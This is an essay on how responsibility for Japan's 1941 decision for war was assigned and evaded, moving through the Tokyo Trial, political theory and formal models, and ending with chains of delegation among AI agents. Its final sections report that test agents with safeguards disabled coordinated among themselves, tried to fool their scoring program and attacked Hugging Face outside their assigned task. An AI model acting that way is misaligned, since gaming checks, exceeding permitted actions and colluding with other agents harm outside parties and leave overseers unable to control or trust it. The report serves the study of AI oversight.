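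Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, would have acquitted every defendant on every count. According to Futamura's *Japanese Societal Attitudes Towards the Tokyo Trial*, Pal thought that the victors had invented crimes against peace after the event, and that the defendants were not legally responsible for atrocities their troops had committed. He also rejected the conspiracy charge because he found no direct proof of an agreement. He argued that the circumstances of the time, rather than a plan, explained each step from Manchuria to Pearl Harbor.

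Later historians have often shared Pal's doubts about the plan. *The Legacy of the Tokyo Trial*, a chapter on how East Asian countries remember the war, points out that Japan had no plan to attack the Western powers when it invaded Manchuria, and that it made its later decisions in response to sanctions and events in Europe.

This argument undermines the finding of one long conspiracy. It does much less to clear the men who resolved on war in November 1941, since people can decide on war together without having planned it for thirteen years. To acquit them, Pal needed his legal argument, which he reinforced by asking why nobody was trying the victors under the same law. His dissent appeared in Japan in 1952 under a title meaning "The Japan-Is-Not-Guilty View". The title is misleading, because a judge can find that an act broke no law without finding that it was right. Futamura notes that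 several researchers doubt whether Pal meant to clear Japan of all guilt.

The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, accepted much of the judgment but would have acquitted five men, including Hirota, Kido and Tōgō. He did not think a court should punish a minister who had joined a cabinet to prevent war and failed. The majority in effect required such a minister to resign once he had lost the argument. Röling's view is fairer to individuals, but it would have excused most of the leaders who had doubts in 1941 and left Tōjō and a few officers to answer for a policy they had all approved.

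### The missing defendant

Bernard objected that a principal author of the war, meaning the emperor, had escaped prosecution. Webb did not dissent from the verdicts, but he thought the emperor's immunity was a reason to spare the lives of men who had served under him.

The Allies chose not to try the emperor for political reasons. Australia and some other Allies wanted to charge him, but according to *The Legacy of the Tokyo Trial*, General MacArthur's headquarters refused because it wanted to use the emperor's authority to keep Japan stable while it carried out its reforms. Because no court weighed the evidence about his conduct, the decision not to charge him does not amount to an acquittal.

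The court convicted Kido, the emperor's chief adviser, without settling what power the emperor had. The judges blamed Kido for not advising the emperor "to take any stand against war", particularly at an earlier stage, when it might have been more effective. But if a stand by the emperor could have been effective, the emperor too was responsible for not taking one. If he could only approve what his ministers brought him, Kido's failure to advise him mattered much less.

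The emperor's absence from the trial also confused the public. Soldiers and civilians had fought in his name, and if he bore no responsibility, it was hard to see why those who had obeyed him should. Futamura writes that his absence suggested that responsibility lay with "both everybody and nobody". The philosopher Tsurumi Shunsuke thought most Japanese were relieved not to see him on trial.

### Repentance by the whole nation

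Before the trial, Prince Higashikuni, Japan's first postwar prime minister, had proposed that everyone share the blame. The emperor had refused to appoint Higashikuni, a general, to the same office in October 1941. Higashikuni admitted that the government had made mistakes but said that declining public morality had contributed to the defeat, and he called for "repentance by all Japanese citizens" as the first step in rebuilding the country.

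*The Legacy of the Tokyo Trial* objects that Higashikuni's slogan calling on everyone to repent spread responsibility equally and so shielded those with the largest share. A widow who had worked in a munitions factory and a general who had planned the campaign in China would both repent, and neither would have to explain their decisions. Maruyama saw the same fault in the resignations after the shooting at Toranomon, when people took the blame whether or not they could have prevented it. Higashikuni also asked people to repent for losing the war, not for starting it.

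In the autumn of 1945 the government of his successor, Shidehara Kijūrō, set up a War Investigation Council, which collected documents and questioned former officials and officers about the causes of the war and the defeat. It had no power to punish anyone. The Soviet member of the Allied Council for Japan, a body that advised MacArthur, objected to it, partly because its members included former officers. The government closed it in September 1946, before it produced a final report. Historians lost some useful testimony as a result, because its witnesses could have spoken with less fear than defendants who risked hanging. The closure also left the Tokyo Trial as the only official account of who was responsible.

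Many Japanese were angry with their wartime leaders, often for losing the war. British officials observed that people judged the defendants by the defeat rather than by whether Japan had waged an aggressive war. Futamura quotes a company executive who complained that the public had lived in poverty for a war "that Tōjō had said we would definitely win".

In a government poll in August 1955, about 19 percent of respondents accepted the victors' trial and punishment of Japan's leaders as a matter of course and 66 percent as inevitable, but 63 percent thought it had gone too far. If these figures cover the whole sample, at least 48 percent both accepted the trial and thought it excessive. The poll did not cover whom people would have blamed instead. In more recent polls, 60 or even 70 percent of respondents did not know the details of the trial.

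Tsurumi doubted that the question of responsibility could end with Tōjō as a scapegoat, and he wanted ordinary people to examine themselves as well. He borrowed a scheme from the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who distinguished four kinds of guilt: the criminal guilt of those who broke the law, the political guilt of leaders and citizens, the moral guilt that a person can find only in his own conduct, and guilt before God. Under this scheme, a shopkeeper who cheered the fall of Singapore bears some responsibility without sharing the guilt of the men who ordered the attack. *The Legacy of the Tokyo Trial* contrasts Tsurumi's view with that of Maruyama, who put most of the responsibility on leaders close to the throne and practically absolved most citizens.

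### A newspaper's inquiry

Sixty years after the defeat, the Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, conducted its own inquiry. The paper's chairman, Watanabe Tsuneo, belonged to the wartime generation and was worried about the quarrel over Prime Minister Koizumi Junichirō's visits to Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine to the war dead, which had enshrined fourteen of the defendants in the Tokyo trial in 1978. Watanabe thought the Japanese had never properly examined their leaders' political and moral responsibility.

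In 2005 and 2006 the paper divided the events leading to war and defeat into stages and named the individuals responsible at each major stage. It also asked who was to blame for continuing and losing the war, which the Tokyo judges had not examined. It put the heaviest responsibility on Tōjō and also blamed Konoe, whom no court had tried.

The inquiry examined each stage separately, so it did not have to show that a single plan connected them. An inquiry of this kind can blame officers for seizing Manchuria in 1931 without also blaming them for Pearl Harbor. But it may miss how each stage limited the choices at the next, which is what "submission to accomplished facts" describes. By naming only those who held power at each crisis, it also risks implying that better men in the same offices would have avoided the war.

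### Ishiba's reflection of 2025

In October 2025 the outgoing prime minister, Ishiba Shigeru, took almost the opposite approach. In *On the 80th anniversary of the end of the war* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), he asked why the political system failed to stop a war that many experts thought Japan could not win. His predecessors' statements on the 50th, 60th and 70th anniversaries had not examined this question in depth.

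Ishiba found faults in the constitution, the government, the Diet, the press and the handling of intelligence. He quoted Maruyama on the genrō, and added that party politicians took over the genrō's role for a time in the 1920s and then squandered it. In 1930 the opposition sided with part of the navy and accused the government of infringing the right of supreme command by ratifying a treaty that limited warships. In 1940 the lower house voted 296 to 7 to expel Saitō Takao for questioning the aims of the war in China. Newspapers had meanwhile discovered that war reporting sold well. Elected politicians and editors thus helped to remove the checks on the military, so the failure extended beyond the court, the ministries and the army, where Maruyama had placed it.

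Ishiba's central claim is that reckless solutions gain ground "when responsibility is unclear and situations become deadlocked". On this view, unclear responsibility causes risk-taking, so the 1941 decision could still have been a deliberate gamble. He explained how the system failed and quoted Nagano and Tōjō urging boldness, but he did not say who was responsible for the decision, which of the people who ran the system could have acted differently, or what part the emperor played.

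Ishiba's text had less authority than the earlier statements because the cabinet did not approve it. He presented it as a compilation of his own thinking (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister Ishiba*, 2025). Nakamura's *Ishiba stresses lessons of war, civilian control* (2025) observed that he concentrated on civilian control of the military and avoided divisive questions of history. An editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper Akahata, published in English as Japan Press Weekly's *PM Ishiba in his message on 80th year of war’s end expresses no remorse* (2025), accused him of avoiding the most important question. Xinhua's *Japan PM urges facing history squarely on WWII anniversary* (2025) complained that key expressions were missing or inadequate. Ishiba did uphold earlier cabinets' positions on history, which include the 1995 apology for colonial rule and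 aggression. But he asked why Japan had entered a war it was likely to lose, and people in the countries Japan invaded have little reason to think the war was wrong because Japan was likely to lose it.

### The victims outside the room

China, India and the Philippines each had a judge at the International Military Tribunal for the Far East in Tokyo, but Korea, which Japan had ruled since 1910, had none. Britain, France and the Netherlands also had judges, and all three wanted to keep colonies in Asia. The historian Awaya Kentarō argues that for this reason the Allies did not adequately prosecute crimes against Koreans and other colonial subjects. Although the Philippines had a judge, the tribunal did not count it as a separate victim of aggression. It treated Japan's invasion as part of the war against the United States because the islands had not been fully sovereign.

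*The Legacy of the Tokyo Trial* reports that other Allied courts prosecuted 148 Koreans who had served in the Japanese forces and sentenced 23 of them to death. When the occupation ended in 1952, 29 Koreans were still in Sugamo Prison. They had lost their Japanese citizenship by then, and after their release the Japanese government refused them military pensions for that reason.

In December 2000, women's organisations from Japan and six other parts of Asia held a tribunal of their own in Tokyo. They heard testimony from former soldiers and from women whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. The four judges, from the United States, Argentina, Britain and Kenya, found Tōjō, other leaders and the emperor guilty of crimes against humanity. Their verdict had no legal force and concerned the treatment of the women rather than the decision to go to war.

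## Whether Japan's case was distinctive

Japan's unusual constitution may explain why ministers blamed one another, or they may have behaved as officials in any large organisation do. Two general theories of responsibility, neither about Japan, support the second explanation.

### Many hands and rule by nobody

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejects the two usual responses, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. The person at the top may have been unable to prevent the harm, or may "take responsibility" without suffering for it. Blaming the whole organisation treats its reckless and careful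 members alike.

Under the test Thompson prefers in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is responsible for an outcome if something he did or failed to do helped cause it, and he did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse someone who should have known, and officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options.

The most troublesome excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." It is often true in organisations, where one official can replace another. But if it clears the first official, it also clears each possible replacement, and nobody is left to blame. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else had been ready to bring that outcome about.

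The excuse that one man's vote changed nothing was weaker in Tokyo than in many governments. If a committee of five votes unanimously for war when a majority is enough, each member can make that excuse, but if the rules require unanimity, each of them could have stopped it. Japan's cabinet required unanimity, so Tōgō and Kaya could each have blocked the decision in November 1941, at least until someone formed another cabinet.

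Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' individual faults, so he also looks for people who could have repaired the organisation but did not. In Japan, one candidate is Hirota, whose cabinet restored a rule in 1936 that only serving officers could be war or navy minister, which made it easier for the army to bring down later cabinets. Another is the emperor, because only he could propose amendments to the constitution.

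*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that Thompson and others give up too quickly on assigning responsibility to individuals. It attributes the apparent shortage of individual responsibility mainly to the methods people use to look for it.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt, a refugee from Nazi Germany, was more interested in what it is like to live under such a system. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) defined bureaucracy as rule by an intricate system of offices in which nobody can be held responsible, or "rule by Nobody". She reasoned that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, this is the worst kind, because there is no one to ask for an account. She calls it "a tyranny without a tyrant" in the essay's conclusion, which The New York Review of Books reprinted in 2013.

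Arendt's theory implies that replacing the people in a bureaucracy should make little difference. Japan changed its premier, foreign minister and navy minister in October 1941 and was at war within eight weeks, which fits her theory. But the army staff did not regard ministers as interchangeable, since they had feared what would happen if the new foreign minister, Tōgō, resigned.

Arendt held that individuals remained responsible even under rule by nobody. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a lecture from the 1960s that The Montréal Review republished in 2023, she discussed the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She said that political scientists can describe officials as cogs in a machine, but a court will ask a man who pleads that he was a cog why he became or remained one. The Tokyo judges had raised much the same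 question about cabinet ministers when they pointed out that a minister may resign.

Arendt was equally severe on officials who said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. She said that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil. Her criticism applies less well to Tōgō. She was thinking of men who had served a criminal regime for years, whereas he joined a cabinet to prevent a war and won some real concessions before he gave in.

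Her critics doubt that she can hold both positions. *Moral Responsibility for Banal Evil* argues that her picture of Eichmann as a "nobody" undermines the grounds for holding him responsible, but that a different reading of the banality of evil avoids this conclusion. Maruyama's theory has a similar difficulty, because the more completely the system explains what ministers did, the harder it is to blame them for it.

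### Four governments compared

The table compares Japan with the European powers in July 1914, Nazi Germany, and the United States during its escalation in Vietnam.

| Question | Japan, 1941 | European powers, July 1914 | Nazi Germany | United States in Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a final arbiter? | Only the emperor, who by custom approved agreed advice | Usually a monarch or cabinet in each state, but nobody above the states | Hitler | The president |
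| Could anyone overrule the services? | The cabinet could not, and the emperor never tried to forbid war | Yes in principle, but war plans left little time | Hitler could and did | The president could and did |
| Could doubters speak? | Yes, at some risk to the cabinet and to themselves | Yes; two British ministers resigned | Seldom, and there was no working cabinet to hear them | Yes, though the president could ignore them |
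| Did insubordinate officers suffer? | Seldom for starting fights abroad, severely for revolt at home | Not consistently | Yes for defying Hitler, but he rewarded initiative in his name | Sometimes |
| Did leaders later disown the decision? | Many said they had privately opposed it | Governments blamed one another | Most blamed Hitler | Some called it a mistake but admitted their part |

### July 1914

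*A High-Stakes Gamble* (Kingston, 2014), a review of Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941*, finds her account uncannily similar to Christopher Clark's account of July 1914 in *The Sleepwalkers*. According to Kingston, European leaders had persuaded themselves that war could never happen because Britain and Germany traded so heavily with each other. In Japan, very few leaders wanted war with the United States, but each waited for someone else to prevent it, and pride and institutional loyalty kept them from repeating in public the doubts they expressed in private.

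The closest parallel to Japan is Germany in July 1914. On 30 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was pressing Austria-Hungary to accept mediation while the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, was urging it to mobilise. The Austrian foreign minister asked which of them was in charge. The two systems were similar because the Japanese army had modelled its independent general staff on Prussia's. As in Japan, Germany's chief of staff had direct access to a monarch who commanded the forces, and the head of government could not give him orders.

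"Sleepwalking" describes Tokyo less well. Japan's leaders had estimates of oil and shipping, debated a plan for remaining at peace, and fixed a date for war. Kingston himself writes that they set unrealistic deadlines for diplomacy, with war as the default. He also quotes Maruyama's concession, in a 1949 essay, that the leaders, "though wanting to avoid it, … deliberately chose the path that led to it".

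### Nazi Germany

Unlike Japan, Germany under Hitler had a man who could settle any dispute, but he seldom used this power in civil government. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, describes a dictator who disliked reading documents, rarely wrote anything himself and thought that many problems would solve themselves if left alone. Hitler's cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October Hans Lammers, the official who connected Hitler with the ministries, had to beg an adjutant for an audience because he had not been able to report to Hitler in detail for nearly seven weeks.

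Officials filled the gap by guessing what Hitler wanted. The London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox* explains that rival Nazi institutions competed to make up his mind for him. He often watched a subordinate develop a policy, then adopted it as his own irrevocable decision. Officials who guessed well could expect promotion, so they had reason to propose more extreme plans than their rivals did.

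Like German officials, Japanese officers and ministers acted on what they thought their ruler wanted, as the navy did before it sent the Yamato to Okinawa. The habit therefore does not require a sacred emperor or a divided command. But a German official who guessed wrong could find out, because Hitler could overrule him and enforce the decision. In Japan, even the emperor's approval did not always settle an argument, as the fate of the September policy showed.

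Kershaw's account applies mainly to civil administration. From the middle of the war, Hitler intervened in military operations every day, often disastrously, so having a supreme commander who overrules his generals does not guarantee good strategy. Hitler had the authority to choose war and chose it, but like Hirohito he answered to nobody while he ruled.

Stevens treats Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union as more alike than this evidence allows. He borrows Arendt's image of the totalitarian state as an onion, with layers around a leader who serves as a "blind center", so that officials at every level can feel they are not responsible. Kershaw, however, portrays Stalin as a dictator who chaired the important committees and sent out a stream of directives. In Japan, an officer's fate in the 1930s depended on whether he had defied the emperor at home or extended his empire abroad. The authorities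 executed nineteen people for the 1936 revolt, although Stevens writes that the rebels received only mild punishment. The officers who started the fighting in Manchuria won praise and promotion.

### Vietnam

The United States had a president with clear authority over the armed forces, yet it fought a long war in Vietnam that many of its leaders doubted it could win. The number of American troops there rose from about 16,000 at the end of 1963 to more than 500,000 in 1968. In the summer of 1965 George Ball, the under-secretary of state, argued for cutting American losses. President Lyndon Johnson heard him out but sent more troops. He also overruled the military, which wanted him to call up the reserves.

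*The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (1979), by Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, argues that American presidents heard a range of views and were often pessimistic, but kept going because they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. This closely resembles the argument that Japan's leaders knew the odds in 1941 and gambled. A government with clear lines of authority can therefore still choose a bad war, or go deeper into one by small steps.

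The difference is clearer in what officials said afterwards. Robert McNamara, who had helped plan the escalation in Vietnam as defence secretary, wrote in his 1995 memoir that "we were wrong, terribly wrong". Critics thought this came far too late, but he was admitting that a policy he had helped make was wrong. Japanese defendants more often said that they had opposed the war and that the matter had already been settled.

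Responsibility for acts of insubordination could be unclear even in Washington. The air force removed General John Lavelle in 1972 over bombing raids on North Vietnam that his superiors said they had not authorised. White House recordings released much later suggest that President Richard Nixon had approved of such raids.

### An unusual combination

Other states have had ceremonial monarchs, rival services and disobedient colonels, but those who think Japan was distinctive can argue that few have had all three at once under rules like Japan's. Japan's sacred sovereign rarely overruled anyone, and its army and navy could each bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister. Imperial Germany came close, but its army lacked that power and, in July 1914, had no rival service of equal weight.

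This combination made retreat especially hard. In March 1968 Johnson limited the bombing of North Vietnam, called for talks and announced that he would not stand for re-election. He did not need the army and the air force to agree with each other first. Having an arbiter made withdrawal possible, though not quick, and American troops fought on until 1973. Konoe had no such choice in October 1941 because he could not overrule Tōjō.

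The argument that Japan's case was not distinctive starts from similar excuses made by American officials. Thompson based his 1980 article on excuses these officials had used. They included "It's not my job", according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of student notes on the article. Maruyama called this excuse refuge in jurisdiction and thought it typical of Japan's wartime leaders.

Submission to accomplished facts is not peculiar to Japan either. Arendt recalled how, when Hitler came to power in 1933, respected Germans in every profession changed their opinions almost overnight. She said they were impressed by his success and "unable to pit their own judgment against the verdict of History". German officials later accepted one anti-Jewish measure after another on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse. These Germans lived under a dictator, in the country Maruyama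 contrasted with Japan. Experiments on conformity also give little reason to think the Japanese are especially prone to going along with others.

Both sides can be right, because one describes institutions and the other describes behaviour. Deferring, guessing and shifting blame are common, but Japan's arrangement of vetoes was rare. If so, the rules explain more of what was distinctive about 1941 than the mentality does, since the same mentality appears under very different rules.

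These comparisons are limited because all four cases ended in disaster. Governments with timid advisers and responsibility spread among many officials must also have avoided wars, but nobody investigates those cases to assign responsibility. The table can therefore show that Japan's failings were not unique, but not how much each of them raised the risk of war.

### Fukushima and the appeal to culture

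A dispute in 2012 tested the cultural explanation again. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit north-eastern Japan, and three reactors melted down at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) plant at Fukushima Daiichi. The Diet appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012. *The Fukushima report hides behind the cultural curtain*, an article by the historian Naoko Shimazu, quotes the commission's verdict that the accident was a "profoundly man-made disaster".

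In a foreword to the English version, the chairman, Kurokawa Kiyoshi, called it a disaster "Made in Japan". He said its fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience", a reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and insularity. *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima* (2012), a post to a University of Tokyo mailing list, quotes the passage. Kurokawa added that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese had been in the place of those responsible, which extends to a whole nation the excuse that someone else would have done it.

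The political scientist Gerald Curtis called blaming culture "the ultimate cop-out". "If culture explains behavior," he said, "then no one has to take responsibility" (quoted in The Japan Times, *Ineligible corporate governance*, 2012). The commission had found that people in the nuclear industry put their organisations' interests before the public's. If that is Japanese culture, Curtis wrote in *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture* (2012), "then we are all Japanese". He compared the disaster with the American financial crash of 2008, after which few individuals had to answer for what they did.

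He also argued that people make choices in any culture, as Jeffrey Broadbent explained on the mailing list, and gave as an example Tepco's decision to ignore government recommendations to strengthen its defences. The Onagawa nuclear station, which belonged to a different Japanese company, supports his argument. Its builders had presumably grown up with the same conventions about obedience and authority, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely, even though it was closer to the epicentre.

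Gregory Kasza, who agreed with much of the criticism, replied on the list that it was irrelevant whether a particular Japanese person failed to match a cultural stereotype. He has a point, because a culture can make silence more likely without silencing everyone, so one prudent company does not refute the claim. But showing such a tendency requires comparing many people or firms across countries, which the foreword did not do.

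Gregory Clark's *My time in Japan's closed nuclear village* (2012) offers better evidence for a local cause. Clark, a foreigner, sat on Japan's nuclear safety committees for three years in the decade before the accident. He remembered hearing repeatedly that countries such as the United States and the Soviet Union lacked Japan's thoroughness and attention to quality, and he found this complacency appalling. A belief in national superiority could weaken safety checks, but it differs from obedience or groupism because particular people held it and taught it to others.

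The Japanese version of the report weakens the cultural explanation further. Richard Katz asked why Kurokawa had written two forewords, one for foreign readers that blamed culture and one in Japanese that discussed regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Someone familiar with Kurokawa's thinking told Michio Nitta that Kurokawa had held the cultural view before the report. Nitta found that the parts of the report he had checked analysed institutions and organisations well. The chairman's generalisation about culture was therefore not the commission's main finding.

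Some Japanese critics connected the accident directly with Maruyama's theory. A columnist in The Japan Times chose *musekinin*, "irresponsibility", as his word for 2012. He recalled the playwright Inoue Hisashi asking him in 1974 why any Japanese should feel obliged to take responsibility for anything if the emperor did not have to take responsibility for the war. This explains irresponsibility by precedent rather than by an ancient national character. It might apply to company directors in 2011, but not to the ministers of 1941, who had no such precedent.

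The American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 also avoided naming individuals, stating that it did not aim to assign individual blame. Thompson reports that critics, including victims' families, objected. One called the result an "imprecise, anodyne and impersonal assignment of responsibility". A co-chairman later gave a political reason. The commission's ten members were split evenly between the two parties, and he thought a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

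## Formal models and AI agents in chains of delegation

Thompson counted an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) use a stricter test, precise enough to prove theorems about. Under this test, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if the agent had a way to prevent it no matter what anyone else did. An agent can be a person, an organisation or a computer program. The test comes from the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt named and argued against in 1969.

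In these papers, diffusion of responsibility means that more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Jiang and Naumov give the example of two factories on a river, where the fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other.

A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support him. Suppose neither does, and he later turns out to have been innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible under the test.

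### Two imaginary wars

The same reasoning applies to an invented state in which an army and a navy each choose war or peace without knowing the other's choice. In one version, the state goes to war only if both choose war. In the other, it goes to war if either does, so neither service can prevent war alone.

| Choices | War needs both services | Neither service can stop war alone |
|---|---|---|
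| Both choose war | War, and both are responsible (diffusion) | War, and neither is responsible (gap) |
| One chooses war, the other peace | Peace | War, and neither is responsible (gap) |
| Both choose peace | Peace | Peace |

If war requires both services to agree, it makes no difference whether they choose at the same time or in turn, because each can still refuse. If neither can stop war alone, the order matters. Suppose the navy announces its choice first. If it chooses peace and the army then chooses war, the army alone is responsible, since it knew it could secure peace. But if the navy chooses war, the responsibility gap remains. The army can no longer stop the war, and the navy could never have guaranteed peace, because the army might have chosen war.

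In a formal model, whether each minister in Japan's cabinet of November 1941 was responsible for the war depends on whether he could have prevented it by refusing his assent. The cabinet's unanimity suggests that he could. But if a refusal would only have brought in a new cabinet that went to war anyway, no minister could have prevented the war alone, and the model would leave a responsibility gap, with no minister individually responsible. The model cannot settle which case applies, because who could block what is one of its assumptions. It also leaves out what the ministers intended and whether anyone could hold them to account.

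### The price of a single responsible person

Naumov and Tao asked which procedures never diffuse responsibility, for good outcomes or bad, when agents act in turn and know every earlier move. They call an agent a dictator if that agent can secure any possible outcome whatever the others do. An elected dictatorship is a procedure that always reaches a point where some agent is a dictator, though which one may depend on earlier moves. Their main theorem is that every procedure free of diffusion is an elected dictatorship.

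The proof begins by simplifying the procedure, for instance by merging two consecutive choices by the same agent, which does not change the outcomes each agent can guarantee. Suppose one agent who might make the final choice can choose war or peace, but another cannot choose war. An earlier agent who could have sent the matter to the second could have ruled out war. If that agent instead sends it to the first, who chooses war, both the earlier agent and the one who chose war could have prevented it, so both are responsible. Diffusion also arises if an earlier agent could have ended the matter with a different result instead of passing it on. To avoid diffusion, every agent who might make the final choice must be able to choose any outcome, which makes that agent a dictator.

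If a procedure with only two agents avoids shared responsibility, one of them must be a dictator from the start. Naumov and Tao treat the procedure as a race to gain full control first. In a finite two-player game with no hidden moves and no draws, one player can always force a win, so one of the agents can secure any outcome from the beginning. An army and a navy that decided openly and in turn could therefore avoid shared responsibility only if one were subordinate to the other.

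More arrangements are possible with three agents. In one of the paper's examples, a colonial assembly passes a bill and sends it to the governor or the king. The governor can return it to the assembly for a final vote or refer it to the king. Whoever receives the bill last decides alone, but nobody has that power at the start. The navy minister seemed to be electing such a dictator when he left the choice to Konoe in October 1941, but Konoe could not make the army accept peace.

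Concentrating power does not always prevent diffusion of responsibility. The US Congress can pass a bill over the president's veto, so it can secure either outcome. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override him, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since he could have signed it. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, because the voters do not act in turn. With three or more voters, though, none could have prevented the result alone, so the ballot leaves a responsibility gap.

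A small table is enough to check two services, but large groups are much harder to check. Jiang and Naumov studied agents who each act once in a fixed order, under rules written as a logical formula. They proved that testing such rules for diffusion is Π₂-complete and testing them for gaps is Π₃-complete. Both are classes of problems with no known method that stays fast as the number of agents grows. Oddly, testing for both faults together is only Π₂-complete, an easier class than testing for gaps alone.

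### When one AI agent hands work to another

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. It can also pass parts of its task to other agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip. That agent gives the booking to a second agent, which gives the payment to a third, which pays the wrong company. The user has never heard of the third agent and could not reasonably have checked its work.

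In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind warn that a long chain of delegation can create an "accountability vacuum", because the person who wanted something done is so far from whoever did it. They also worry about a zone of indifference, the range of instructions an agent carries out without scrutiny. If every agent passes on any request that breaks no obvious rule, a small misunderstanding can pass far down the chain.

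The proposed remedy is the "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, for new authority. In the example, the booking agent would have to answer for the payment or go back to the user before delegating it. It could not claim that payments were another agent's business, the excuse Maruyama called refuge in jurisdiction.

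Accepting liability means little unless the agent has something to lose. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before starting work and forfeit it if they fail, but some person or company has to supply the money. Jiang and Naumov think that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Agents can also ask the principal for approval, but people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. The human then becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame without having had real control. The minister who stamped whatever his officials sent him was in a similar position, although he had the legal power to refuse.

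Any such scheme needs records that show who delegated what. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five things that a record must make it possible to establish:

- what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it
- the circumstances, including failed attempts, retries and approvals
- whether the action complied with the rules
- who was responsible, along the whole chain from the user to the final tool
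- whether anyone has altered the record

A single omission can make a record useless for a particular purpose. If a rule requires a person's approval before an agent sends an email, but the log doesn't record approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule.

Some of this can already be done with little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and keeps a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless actions. But it was more reliable at recording which agent acted than at recording the chain of agents behind the action. A ringi document has the opposite fault, since it preserves every seal but not the conversations that produced the agreement.

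### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. It invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

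Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not included that check.

Some agents became coordinators, although nobody had appointed a leader. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents developed conventions, with words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner", to avoid disrupting one another's work. METR thinks that together they reached several goals that similar agents probably could not have reached alone, but says it would need further experiments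 to judge how hard those goals were.

No person authorised the attack, and the agents relied on one another's approval. Their instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in its assigned target, and METR found from their written reasoning that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One of the other AI agents METR used to help read the evidence suggested that a malicious act might be less worrying because the agent responsible had approval "from the board". The board consisted of other agents with no authority to approve anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, says that at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

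People had authorised the test, however, and had chances to stop it. OpenAI's technical report states that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The incident leaders had not grasped the significance of the message board. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

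OpenAI acknowledged failures as a company. In its report, it called the models' actions "unintended", conceded that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a faster response, and set out changes to security, monitoring and training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI's report refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" in its account of June and early July, without naming them. Leaving out names can help engineers speak openly about mistakes, but outsiders then cannot tell who decided to let the June run continue.

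METR could not answer that question either. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation, and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from the published text. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller inquiries to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work.

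### How far the analogy goes

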